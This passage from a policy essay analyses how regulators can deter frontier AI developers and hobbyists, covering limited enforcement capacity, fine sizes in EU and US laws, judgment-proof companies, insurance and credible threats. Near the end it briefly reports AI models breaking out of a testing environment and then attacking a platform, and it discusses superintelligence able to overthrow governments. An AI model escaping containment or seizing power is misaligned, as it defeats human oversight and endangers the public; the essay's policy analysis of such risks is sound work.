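Now suppose that there are 10,000 hobbyists and the regulator can bring 100 cases, and that q is 10%. A capacity of 1% is realistic for a large population, since the US tax authority can audit fewer than 1% of returns a year, according to Chassang and colleagues. The first 100 hobbyists in line face certain punishment, so those who can comply do. About 10 cannot, and they use up 10 cases. The remaining 90 cases are enough to threaten the next 90 hobbyists, of whom about 9 will violate anyway. That leaves 81 cases for the next 81 people, and so on. The total is

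100 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 100 / 0.1 = 1,000.

In a large population, the share with a reason to comply is therefore α/q, which here is 1% divided by 10%, or 10%. About 900 of the first 1,000 hobbyists comply, the other 100 use up every case, and the remaining 9,000 can ignore the law. To deter everyone able to comply, the regulator would need a capacity of at least q, or 1,000 cases instead of 100.

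| Actor | Actors ahead in line | Chance that a case is still available |
|---|---|---|
| 1st developer | 0 | 100% |
| 5th developer | 4 | 81% |
| 10th developer | 9 | 63% |
| 800th hobbyist | 799 | About 99% |
| 1,000th hobbyist | 999 | About 50% |
| 1,200th hobbyist | 1,199 | About 2% |

As the regulator works through its enforcement order, the chance that it still has a case available for the next actor falls gradually among the developers but collapses among the hobbyists. Nobody can predict whether any of nine companies will violate the rules, but among 2,000 hobbyists with a 10% failure rate, close to 200 violations are certain. Hobbyists later in the order therefore know that the regulator will have no cases left for them.

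A larger penalty raises compliance in a small group, because the last person in line still has a real chance of paying it. Chassang and colleagues show that in a very large population, adding a penalty to the amount owed leaves the share α/q unchanged, because people beyond that point have essentially no chance of an audit. In the hobbyist example, a fine of twice the gain deters people up to about the 1,000th in line, and a fine of ten times the gain deters them only up to about the 1,120th.

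The limit of α/q applies when the regulator picks violators in a fixed order, and a lottery can sometimes do better. Suppose the fine is 20 times the gain and the regulator picks violators at random. If only the 1,000 hobbyists who cannot comply break the rule, each faces a 10% chance of a fine, and the expected fine is twice the gain. The other 9,000 have good reason to comply. But if more than 2,000 people break the rule, the expected fine is less than the gain, and everyone else has a reason to break it too. The lottery also works only if hobbyists can pay the fine, which the next section discusses.

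### What happened in the laboratory

These models assume that everyone reasons perfectly and expects others to do the same. Chassang and colleagues tested this assumption online in 2020, in 20 sessions with 40 paid participants each. Participants played in groups of ten. Each started with 100 points and owed all of them, but could settle during a 30-second round for an amount that rose from 80 to 92 points. The game prevented two players in each group from settling. After the round, two of the players who had not settled were audited and lost all their points. Capacity and q were therefore both 20%, so in theory nearly everyone who could settle should have done so under an announced order.

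| What players knew | Share settling, of those able to |
|---|---|
| Audits were random | 47.7% |
| Their own place in the audit order | 54.4% |
| Their place, and how many in the group had settled | 59.6% |
| Their updated place, after removing those ahead who had settled | 66.6% |

Announcing an order raised compliance, but it remained far below the theoretical 100%. Players earned about $3.20 on average from the game, while settling immediately brought about $0.99, so holding out was often more profitable. Because so many players refused, two audits were too few to make settling the better choice.

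The results under random audits did not match the theory either. Most groups ended up somewhere in the middle, rather than settling almost completely or hardly at all as the theory predicts. The two-outcome model therefore describes the incentives better than it predicts what people do in a short game with strangers.

Telling players their updated place in line produced the largest improvement. In theory, this should not have mattered in a large group, because players could have worked out for themselves who would settle. Chassang and colleagues found that the information helped by moving more players to the top of the line, where settling was obviously the right choice. It did not make players better strategists, since the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared players facing equally difficult decisions.

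The number of steps people can reason through matters most in a long line. Chassang and colleagues note that in many experiments most players think fewer than two rounds ahead. Among the 10,000 hobbyists, the threat deters the first 100 without their having to predict what anyone else will do. One step of reasoning about others extends the threat to 190 people and a second extends it to 271, still far from 1,000. The tenth large developer also has to reason through the companies ahead of it, but there are only nine to watch and it has lawyers to help. A regulator could make that developer's decision simpler by publishing which companies have complied. California already does part of this by requiring large developers to publish their safety plans, though a published plan does not prove that the company follows it.

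### Concentrating on part of the population

A regulator that cannot rank everyone can still concentrate enforcement on one group. Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, give the example of taxpayers who can each gain $100 by claiming a false deduction, with a penalty of $1,000. The tax authority has enough staff to audit 6% of them. If it spreads audits evenly, the expected penalty is $60 and everyone cheats. If it announces that it will audit only people whose names begin with A to M, the audit rate for that group doubles to 12% and the expected penalty rises to $120. That half of the population stops cheating, and the authority loses nothing because the other half was already cheating.

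Lando and Shavell show that when enforcement resources are below a critical level, the best policy is often to concentrate them all on one group and leave everyone else alone. That group should be as large as the regulator can cover at the most productive rate of enforcement. If that rate is 30% and the staff can manage only 15% across a whole city, they should cover half the city at 30%.

Lando and Shavell's two groups are identical, so the advantage comes only from concentrating enforcement on one of them. Under a law with a high coverage threshold, developers also know in advance which group the regulator will watch, and that group is easier to find and fine. But Lando and Shavell set two conditions, and an AI law may not meet both. The targets must know that the regulator is watching them, which is easy with ten developers, and they must find it hard to leave the group. People will not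 change their surnames to avoid an audit, but a developer near the compute threshold might train a slightly smaller model to avoid coverage.

The third condition is that the regulator cannot readily hire more staff. If it could add investigators at a constant cost, concentrating them would have no advantage, because enforcement worth paying for in one group would be worth paying for in an identical group. Lando and Shavell think this condition usually holds in the short run, since new staff need training and budgets are set through politics. The shortage of people who understand frontier AI makes it a reasonable assumption for AI regulators.

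Spreading enforcement thinly can still be better if most potential violators have very little to gain, because even a small risk of sanctions would then deter many of them. This could be true of hobbyists who modify models out of curiosity, as long as they know about the risk.

When groups differ, Chassang and colleagues decide which should come first by dividing the amount the government collects from people who comply by the audit capacity used up by those who don't. With a q of 5%, there are 19 compliant developers for each violator, compared with nine compliant hobbyists at a q of 10%. On that basis alone, developers come first. But a case against a large company takes far more work. If it used 50 times as much capacity as a case against a hobbyist, the developers' score would drop from 19 to 0.38, well below the hobbyists' nine. Developers would then come first only if a developer's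 compliance prevented at least about 24 times as much harm as a hobbyist's. This is plausible for catastrophic risks from the most capable models, but much less obvious for sexual images made without consent.

Kleiman suggested enforcing in stages. The authorities concentrate on one group until violations fall, leave a smaller staff there to maintain the threat, and move the others to the next group. A regulator might begin with the largest developers and later turn to smaller companies. The number of groups it can cover depends on how many members of each group keep violating, because those cases tie up staff permanently.

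### Threats that seldom have to be carried out

A threat against someone who rarely breaks the rule costs little to maintain. In *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, Shimshack and Ward (2018) express this cost as c × P × V, where c is the regulator's cost per unit of penalty, P is the expected penalty for a violation and V is the number of violations. If two companies face the same P, the one that violates ten times as often costs the regulator ten times as much.

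Shimshack and Ward tested the idea on water pollution from 1,001 large industrial plants in 29 US states from January 2000 to May 2006. About a third of the plants committed a total of 2,400 serious violations of discharge limits under the Clean Water Act. Regulators imposed few fines, and the median was only $5,000. Frequent violators, defined as plants with at least four months of violations, paid about six times as much per violation as other plants.

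Shimshack and Ward measured how plants responded to fines that regulators in the same state had recently imposed on other plants. A plant could not have caused those fines by its own conduct, but could learn from them how strict its regulator was. When the expected penalty rose, frequent violators reduced their violations more in absolute terms, but infrequent violators reduced theirs by a larger percentage. A 10% rise in the penalty measure cut violations by roughly 1.5% to 2% among infrequent violators, compared with 0.8% to 1% among frequent violators.

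Shimshack and Ward found that, after accounting for the cost of sanctions, an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators rather than frequent ones, because infrequent violators cost less to threaten. Frequent violators responded more, so a regulator that looked only at plants' responses would have pursued them even harder and prevented fewer violations for its money.

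This evidence comes from real companies, which makes it more persuasive than a laboratory game with small stakes. But the study compares large plants only with each other. Shimshack and Ward left out minor facilities because these did not always have to report their discharges frequently, or to report them to the federal databases at all. So the study supports the claim that a threat takes few resources to maintain when violations are rare, but it supports focusing on large developers only if they rarely violate. The finding also concerns small changes in enforcement, so it does not imply that a regulator should stop punishing frequent violators.

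In the earlier examples, ten developers with a 5% failure rate produce one violation every two years on average, while 10,000 hobbyists with a 10% failure rate produce 1,000 every year. A regulator that can handle one case a year can follow up every violation by a developer, except in the occasional year with two or more.

Political opposition could reduce this advantage. Shimshack and Ward include pressure from industry and politicians in c, the cost of a sanction, but assume that c is the same for all plants. For each euro of penalty, fining a leading AI company might take far more of a regulator's lawyers' time and cause far more political trouble than fining a hobbyist. Threatening the company would still take little effort as long as it believed the threat and complied. The regulator would face the full legal and political burden only if the company defied the threat and the regulator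 had to carry it out.

### What the models assume about violators

All the models assume that the regulator knows whom it is threatening. In Chassang and colleagues' model, the government can put taxpayers in a numbered order and tell each one their place in it. A regulator can do this with ten registered developers, but not with anonymous uploaders. Promising to punish the uploaders first would not help, because none of them would expect the regulator to find them.

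The regulator also has to detect violations. Shimshack and Ward could rely on plants' own discharge reports because lying in them can lead to prison, and earlier studies had found no sign of systematic misreporting. No comparable evidence exists for AI developers' reports on their own safety practices. If developers can hide violations, the regulator might have the capacity to bring a case but no known violator to bring it against, and the other companies might conclude that breaking the rule is safe.

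The calculation for the ten developers assumes that their failures are independent. With a failure rate of 5%, the chance that five or more violate in the same year is less than one in 10,000. But AI companies use similar methods, hire from the same pool and compete for the same customers. If a single cause, such as a flawed testing method they all shared, produced the failures, all ten could violate together in one year out of 20. A regulator able to bring only one case would then face ten violators at once, which would put it in the same position as the hobbyists' regulator.

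Competition could also make one violation lead to others. In the first example, two violators each face an expected fine of €300 million, which is more than the €200 million gain. But suppose a rival's early release means that a developer who waits will lose customers, raising the gain from skipping the safeguard to €350 million. A second developer will then violate too, and the rest of the group will follow after one violation instead of three.

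Finally, these models mostly measure violations or money, and assume that a temporary failure to enforce is tolerable. A tax authority that cannot collect from 9,000 people this year can try again next year, and police who clear one neighbourhood at a time accept crime in the others in the meantime. Regulators could reasonably be as patient with most hobbyists who break AI rules, but waiting would be a serious mistake if even one of them were using an AI model to help make a biological weapon, because enforcement the following year could not undo the harm.

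## When is a sanction too small to matter?

Even a regulator with enough staff to punish every violation will deter nobody if violators gain more from breaking the law than they lose to the penalty. US state laws on frontier AI have this weakness against the largest developers, because the maximum fines are fixed sums that those companies earn in minutes. EU fines increase with the size of the company and are far larger. But no fine or damages award would be large enough for the worst harms, because the harm could exceed everything the developer owns.

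### What the laws allow

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies if a provider withholds documents, gives misleading answers or refuses the Commission access to evaluate its model. Article 99 sets a higher ceiling, 7% or €35 million, for practices that the Act bans. For small companies, Article 99 uses the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with €1 million in turnover could owe at most €70,000.

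The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The penalties apply to large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report an incident or break their own safety plan. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. Changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 sets the same amounts, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

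Several newer bills would impose daily fines. Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September 2026 (PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). It would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026). The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill, would allow $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Great American AI Act would allow $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York's RAISE Act 2.0 bill would raise the state's penalties to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones (PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*).

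The table shows how long a company takes to bring in revenue equal to each of these maximums. The figures for daily penalties are based on a single violation that lasts 30 days.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Company with $40bn a year | Company with $600m a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of turnover or €15m | 11 days | 11 days |
| California SB 53 | $1m | 13 minutes | 15 hours |
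| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, repeat violation | $3m | 39 minutes | 44 hours |
| Schatz–Warner bill | $7.5m over 30 days | 1.6 hours | 4.6 days |
| Frontier Act and Great American AI Act | $30m over 30 days | 6.6 hours | 18 days |
| RAISE Act 2.0, repeat violation | $90m over 30 days | 20 hours | 55 days |

For the larger company, the EU's maximum penalty is $1.2 billion, 1,200 times California's. California's original maximum of $10 million would have made little difference to the company, since it takes in that much in just over two hours.

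Fixed penalties also take the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies that a law covers. Under RAISE Act 2.0, a month-long repeat violation could cost the company with $600 million a year almost two months of revenue, while the larger company would lose less than a day's. A penalty set as a percentage of revenue avoids this, but it can be small for a company that has spent billions on research and has hardly any sales yet. The EU only partly corrects for this by setting the maximum fine at no less than €15 million.

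### Comparing the fine with the gain

Revenue is only a rough guide to whether a fine deters, because the gain from a violation differs greatly between duties in the same law. Publishing a safety plan is easy for a large developer once it has written one, and anyone can see that a plan is missing, so a $1 million fine may well be enough to make the company publish. California also caps the fine at $1 million for a developer that breaks its plan, although the gain could be hundreds of times larger and outsiders might never find out.

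Suppose a new model would add 10% to the revenue of the company with $40 billion a year, and half of the extra revenue would be profit. A safety test that delays the release by 30 days would then cost the company about $165 million in profit. Even if the company were certain to be fined $1 million, the fine would not stop it from skipping the test, and neither would the $90 million in the last row of the table. Under California's law, the attorney general would have to prove about 165 violations to cancel the gain from skipping the test. The EU's maximum would deter the company if it expected at least a 14% chance of having to pay the full $1.2 billion.

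Small fines can still have some deterrent effect because of the findings that accompany them. A developer found to have broken its safety plan could lose customers, and the finding could help victims who later sue. The size of this effect is unknown and depends on whether customers care and whether they can switch to an equally good model.

Unlike a fine, an order to suspend a model takes away the gain itself. If the same company earned 20% of its revenue in the EU and had to withdraw everything it sold there, it would lose about $22 million in revenue a day. The loss would equal the maximum fine after 55 days. The company would save some running costs during the suspension, but customers who had moved to a rival might not return. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

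Federal bills would create similar powers in the United States, mostly for emergencies. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)), which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" (U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026)). Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a release that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage (The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). An independent evaluator who saw such a danger would have 72 hours to report it, and the Commerce Department would then have to convince a federal judge (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety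 bill*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also want a power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would override state AI laws.

A developer that skips a safety test may never meet these emergency conditions. The government would have to show that a catastrophe was close, and the missing test might have supplied the evidence. For ordinary violations, the developer would face only the daily fine. Suspension also hurts the customers who rely on a model, which may make officials reluctant to order it. (The next section discusses when companies believe such threats.)

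### The judgment-proof problem

Regulatory fines punish a broken duty and need not reflect the harm that follows. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, for example, covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, but its maximum fine for a repeat violation works out to less than $60,000 per victim. Damages can fill this gap because they grow with the harm.

In the simplest case, where punishment is certain, Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine equals the harm. A company then goes ahead only when its gain exceeds the harm it causes. But a fine cannot take more than an actor owns. If the actor's wealth is less than the harm, it will still take risks whose harm to others exceeds its own gain. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this situation. An actor is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full penalty or damages it owes, and the part it cannot pay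 does not deter it.

Whether a sanction is too small to deter depends on the ratio of the defendant's wealth to the harm, so the problem can arise with rich defendants as well as the poor ones lawyers usually associate it with. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets could spend $2 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $5 billion to society (0.5% of $1 trillion). But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so the precaution is worth only $0.5 billion to it (0.5% of $100 billion). It therefore doesn't take the precaution, which leaves everyone else with the extra risk.

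A hobbyist with $20,000 faces the same calculation on a smaller scale. Suppose that releasing a model without safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 million in harm, and that a few hours of work would remove the danger. That work would prevent $10,000 in expected harm to society but save the hobbyist only $20 in expected penalties, because a penalty can take no more than the $20,000 they have.

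| | Harm | Assets | Value of precaution to society | Value to the actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $1tn | $100bn | $5bn | $0.5bn |
| Hobbyist | $10m | $20,000 | $10,000 | $20 |

The hobbyist's incentive is 0.2% of what it should be, and the developer's is 10%, although the developer's shortfall is far larger in absolute terms. Damages still work much better on large companies, because the developer can pay in full for harms well below $100 billion and the hobbyist usually cannot.

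The result also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the precaution counts as reasonable care, taking it removes the developer's whole expected liability of $1 billion (1% of $100 billion) under negligence, but only half of it under strict liability. Both savings are less than the precaution's $2 billion cost. A developer with $300 billion in assets would save $3 billion under negligence and $1.5 billion under strict liability, so it would take the precaution only under negligence. The break-even point is $200 billion in assets under negligence and $400 billion under strict liability. Shavell likewise found in a 1986 paper that negligence makes the problem less severe.

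These calculations may understate what a developer has to lose. If investors value the company at $500 billion because of the profits they expect, a ruinous judgment would cost the owners all of that, and even under strict liability the precaution would be worth $2.5 billion to them. But the company could limit that loss by moving a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets. The calculations also assume that victims will certainly win in court. If they had only a 40% chance, the $2.5 billion would fall to $1 billion and the company would again skip the precaution.

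### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed charging companies in advance for catastrophic harm they could never pay for. When an AI system causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation to reflect the risk of that larger harm.

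In the developer example, skipping the precaution adds a 0.5% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The developer could pay only $100 billion of that, so the expected unpaid harm is $4.5 billion (0.5% of $900 billion). If skipping the precaution also creates a 10% chance of a smaller accident that does $100 million in damage, a punitive award of $45 billion after that accident would have an expected cost of $4.5 billion and close the gap. The developer could pay the award, so it would now spend the $2 billion on the precaution.

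The remedy works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. If the chance of the smaller accident were 1%, the award would have to be $450 billion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. A company with $100 billion in assets could pay an award that covers the whole gap only if that chance were at least about 4.5%.

The courts would also have to estimate the 0.5% without any record of AI catastrophes to calculate it from. If the true figure were 0.05%, the right award would be $4.5 billion instead of $45 billion. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 450 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $900 million and would add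 only $90 million to the expected cost of skipping the precaution.

Huge awards for near misses would also give companies a strong reason to hide them. A company that expected a $45 billion bill for reporting an accident might investigate it less thoroughly or settle quietly with the victim. Weil's remedy would therefore need strong protection for whistleblowers, or a large discount for companies that report their own accidents.

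### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure itself fully. If it skips the precaution, insuring the whole $1 trillion would cost at least $10 billion, while its own expected loss is only $1 billion. Most of the premium would go toward protecting other people. Governments could require the insurance anyway, as they do for drivers.

If the insurer can inspect the developer, compulsory insurance restores the developer's incentive to be careful. A $2 billion precaution would cut its premium from about $10 billion to $5 billion. If the insurer cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, it must charge them all the same, and an insured company then has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one that risks its own assets. In Shavell's 1986 analysis, the effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers can observe how careful a company is.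 AI insurers would have trouble doing so, since regulators and developers still disagree about how to measure the most serious risks.

No insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim either, so the insurer would also be judgment-proof. A smaller insurance requirement could still help. Under strict liability, the developer in the example would take the precaution once its insurance and its own assets together exceeded $400 billion, though that is also an enormous sum to insure.

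The sums are more manageable for hobbyists. A $10 million policy would cover the harm in the earlier example, and the insurer might refuse to cover anyone who removed a model's safeguards. But the requirement would be harder to enforce than car insurance, because drivers need number plates and police can stop them. An anonymous person who uploads a modified model would not buy the policy, and the regulator would have to find them first. Compulsory insurance would mostly bind small companies that operate openly.

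### Personal liability for executives

Lawmakers can also overcome the problem of a company's limited assets by punishing the people who run it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops AI superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware. The Frontier Act would allow criminal as well as civil penalties for companies that defy it, WLRN reports. RAISE Act 2.0 takes a milder approach and would require a senior officer to certify the company's filings, according to PYMNTS. Certifying them makes it harder for that officer to claim ignorance later.

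Prison has an advantage over fines because a company can reimburse an executive for a fine but cannot serve a prison sentence for them. The theory suggests using prison for clear breaches of duty, not for every accident. Polinsky and Shavell show that if people go to prison whenever they cause harm, some will be imprisoned for acts whose benefits outweighed the harm, and the state has to pay for their imprisonment. If only those who break a well-chosen standard go to prison, and the sentence is long enough, everyone meets the standard and no one is imprisoned.

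That result assumes that enforcement is certain and courts make no mistakes. In a large AI company, hundreds of people may contribute to a release, and prosecutors would struggle to prove who knew what. A company might give the signing job to someone with little power. Cautious people might also refuse senior safety posts if an honest mistake could send them to prison, leaving the posts to people who worry less about risk. These problems are smaller for specific offences, such as lying to a regulator or ignoring a suspension order, than for breach of a general duty to prevent catastrophe.

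### Ball's objection to tort liability

Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the entity-based proposal, doubts that lawsuits are a good way to govern frontier AI during the transition to more advanced systems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) does not reject tort liability (the law that lets victims sue for harm) in all circumstances. It proposes letting developers volunteer for oversight by a government-authorised private body. If the body certifies that a developer has met a heightened standard of care, the developer gains protection from tort suits over what users do with its models.

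Ball's description of the technology helps explain the appeal of this trade. He writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. A jury hearing a case three years after a release would have to decide what care was reasonable for a system that experts did not fully understand at the time, and by the time it decided, the techniques would have changed. A certifier could update its standard much sooner. Several certifiers would compete, and Ball includes safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

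Under Ball's scheme, developers would meet a standard before any harm occurs, which avoids the judgment-proof problem if the standard is good. If the standard is poor, victims of misuse lose their claim against the developer, and the developer loses a reason to do more than the certifier asks. The scheme also depends on the threat of lawsuits. A developer will accept oversight only if protection from lawsuits is worth more to it than the oversight costs. A developer that expects to win most suits, or to go bankrupt after the worst ones, will not value that protection highly.

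Some members of Congress want stronger liability instead. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat released a draft bill in October 2026 to make it easier for victims to sue AI developers. The Senate negotiators' draft also includes a legal duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan. Stronger liability would help most with harms that a developer can afford to pay for, such as fraud or an ordinary cyberattack. It would also make Ball's protection more valuable, so the two approaches could complement each other.

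### When no court could punish the harm

All these remedies assume that someone will still be able to punish the violator. In the extreme case, the harm destroys the courts or gives the violator enough power to ignore them. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are planning a ban on superintelligence that would address this case. According to WLRN, it covers systems capable of dominating humans, including by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

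In that case the violator expects no sanction after the harm, whatever penalty the statute sets. A developer with $10 trillion in assets would be no easier to deter than one with $100 billion, since nobody would collect from either. Fear of dying in the disaster may still restrain the people involved, but not those who think the danger is exaggerated or who expect to end up in control.

The law therefore has to punish the dangerous act before the harm occurs, as in the earlier chemical tank case. The expected penalty only has to exceed the money saved. In the developer example, skipping the precaution saves $2 billion. If the regulator has a 40% chance of detecting this and imposing a fine, a fine above $5 billion would deter the developer. A company with $100 billion can pay that, although it couldn't pay for the $1 trillion disaster. Existing fines are still too low. For a company with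 $40 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $1.2 billion, so skipping the precaution would leave it $800 million better off even if the fine were certain.

Shavell's 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* gives four considerations for choosing between liability lawsuits after harm and regulation before it. Liability works better when companies know more than the government about the risks and the cost of reducing them. It is also cheaper to run, because courts act only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. Regulation works better when violators could not pay for the harm, or when they might escape a lawsuit because the harm is widespread, slow to appear or hard to trace.

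For catastrophic AI risk, developers' inability to pay for the harm is a strong reason to regulate. So is the difficulty of tracing harm, since a cyberattack or biological weapon may leave little evidence of which model helped to make it. The cost of supervision matters less when a law covers only a few companies. The main difficulty is the government's limited knowledge of the models. Polinsky and Shavell point out that strict liability requires the state to know only the size of the harm, whereas a fault-based rule also requires it to know what the violator gains. A regulator that sets the wrong safety standard could needlessly delay useful models or approve a dangerous one. Shavell recommended using both regulation and liability, which for AI would mean basic duties before release and liability for harms that companies can pay for.

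Some bills set duties that apply before release, but a rich company could treat the penalties as a fee. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without taking part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day (Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). Warner's July 2026 bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights, or trained parameters, at least 21 days before launch. Developers who failed to do so would be fined at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available (PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*). The new model in the earlier example makes about $5.5 million a day in profit, so its developer could pay either minimum fine and keep offering it. A fine above the minimum could change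 that, but an order to withdraw the model would do so more reliably.

Waiting until release may also be too late. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI's models, some of them unreleased, broke out of a testing environment before they attacked Hugging Face. A power to block releases would not have prevented that attack. The Frontier Act's power to suspend development could apply earlier, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the bill would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use.

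Even a rule that applies early enough fails if the punishment comes too late. Someone who expects to gain power over the government within six months has no reason to fear a prosecution that takes two years. The state has to stop such a person's project while it is still under way.

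## What makes a regulator's commitment to punish believable?

A developer will ignore a penalty that it expects the regulator to waive. By the time the regulator has proved a violation, the developer has already skipped the test or released the model, and punishment cannot undo that. Punishment can also mean years in court, disruption for the hospitals and banks that use the model, and conflict with other parts of government. A regulator that weighs these drawbacks only after the violation may sensibly decide to waive the penalty.

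Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956, later included in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*) analysed what makes threats of all kinds believable. Some threats announce what the threatener would want to do anyway, as when a shop says it will match a rival's price cut. A driver's threat to ram any car that fails to give way is harder to believe, because the driver would rather not do it. The driver still gains from being bound to do it, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. Schelling concluded that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For a regulator, this means precommitment, a step taken in advance that binds it to punish or gives it something to lose by backing down.

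### Why a reasonable regulator backs down

In this game, the regulator announces a penalty, the developer decides whether to comply, and if the developer breaks the rule, the regulator decides whether to punish it. Suppose that by punishing, the regulator loses 5 from legal work, disrupted services and political trouble, and gains 3 from future compliance by this company and others. After a violation, the regulator does better by 2 if it backs down. The developer can work this out in advance, so it breaks the rule.

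A milder sanction that costs the regulator 1 and also brings it 3 is believable, because the regulator gains 2 by imposing it. The sanction must still cost the developer more than the violation earns. The table uses the developer from the earlier example, which gains €200 million by skipping a safeguard, and assumes that the regulator detects every violation. The other figures are invented.

| Sanction | Developer's loss | Cost to regulator | Future compliance gained | Would the regulator impose it? | Does it deter? |
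|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the model | €1bn | 5 | 3 | No | No |
| Fine | €300m | 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Public reprimand | €20m | 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes | No |

So a regulator needs a sanction that is large enough to hurt the developer but that the regulator would still be willing to impose. Schelling observed that a threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe, which is the problem with the suspension in the table. No sanction may be suitable for some developers, if every sanction that would hurt them would also leave the regulator worse off by more than 3.

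A regulator's threat can lack credibility even when the regulator is neither weak nor corrupt. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even well-informed officials who share society's goals can get worse results by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a rule. Suppose society would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but would want levees if houses were already there. People who understand this build houses, and the government then builds the levees. If the government could commit itself never to build levees, nobody would build there and no flood control would be needed.

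The mathematics of a simplified case shows what goes wrong. Let x be the developer's level of care, π the punishment that the regulator chooses later, and S(x, π) the welfare of society. After a violation x is fixed, so the regulator picks the π at which

∂S/∂π = 0.

A regulator that could bind itself in advance would also count the effect of expected punishment on care, and would pick the π at which

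∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x) × (dx/dπ) = 0.

The second term is the benefit of deterrence. It disappears once the developer has acted, and the regulator then punishes too little. Kydland and Prescott stress that this problem arises even when a policymaker considers the whole future in making each decision. Nothing makes tomorrow's officials take account of how expectations of their decision affect what people do today.

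A regulator's reputation can partly fill this gap, because developers will judge its next threat by how it handled the last one. Suppose that punishing now brings extra compliance worth b every year from next year onwards, and that backing down brings none. If the regulator values a benefit next year at a fraction δ of the same benefit now, the future compliance is worth b(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals δb/(1 − δ). Writing C for the cost of punishing now, the threat is credible when

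δb/(1 − δ) > C.

With b equal to 1 and δ equal to 0.75, future compliance is worth 3, as in the game above. The sanction that costs 5 would be believable only if δ exceeded 0.83, while the one that costs 1 needs only a δ above 0.5.

An official's δ can be low because of impatience or political insecurity. An official who discounts the future by only 5% a year, but sees a 21% chance each year that the legislature will repeal the law, has a δ of about 0.75. The yearly benefit b depends on how many other companies see the punishment. A tax office that punishes one company can deter thousands of others, but a regulator of ten AI developers can deter only nine.

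Reputation could also fail when the stakes are highest. Suppose everyone knows that the race to build advanced AI will end in a particular year, after which no regulator can control the winner. Punishing a violation in the final year would bring no future compliance, so the regulator would not do it. Punishment in the year before would then not deter violations in the final year, so the regulator would not punish then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Reinhard Selten described this unravelling in 1978 for a chain store facing a series of competitors. Economists later showed that reputation can survive for most of such a game if competitors suspect that the store might prefer fighting them to tolerating them. Nobody knows when an AI race would end, which also helps, but a regulator still has less to gain from its reputation as the end approaches.

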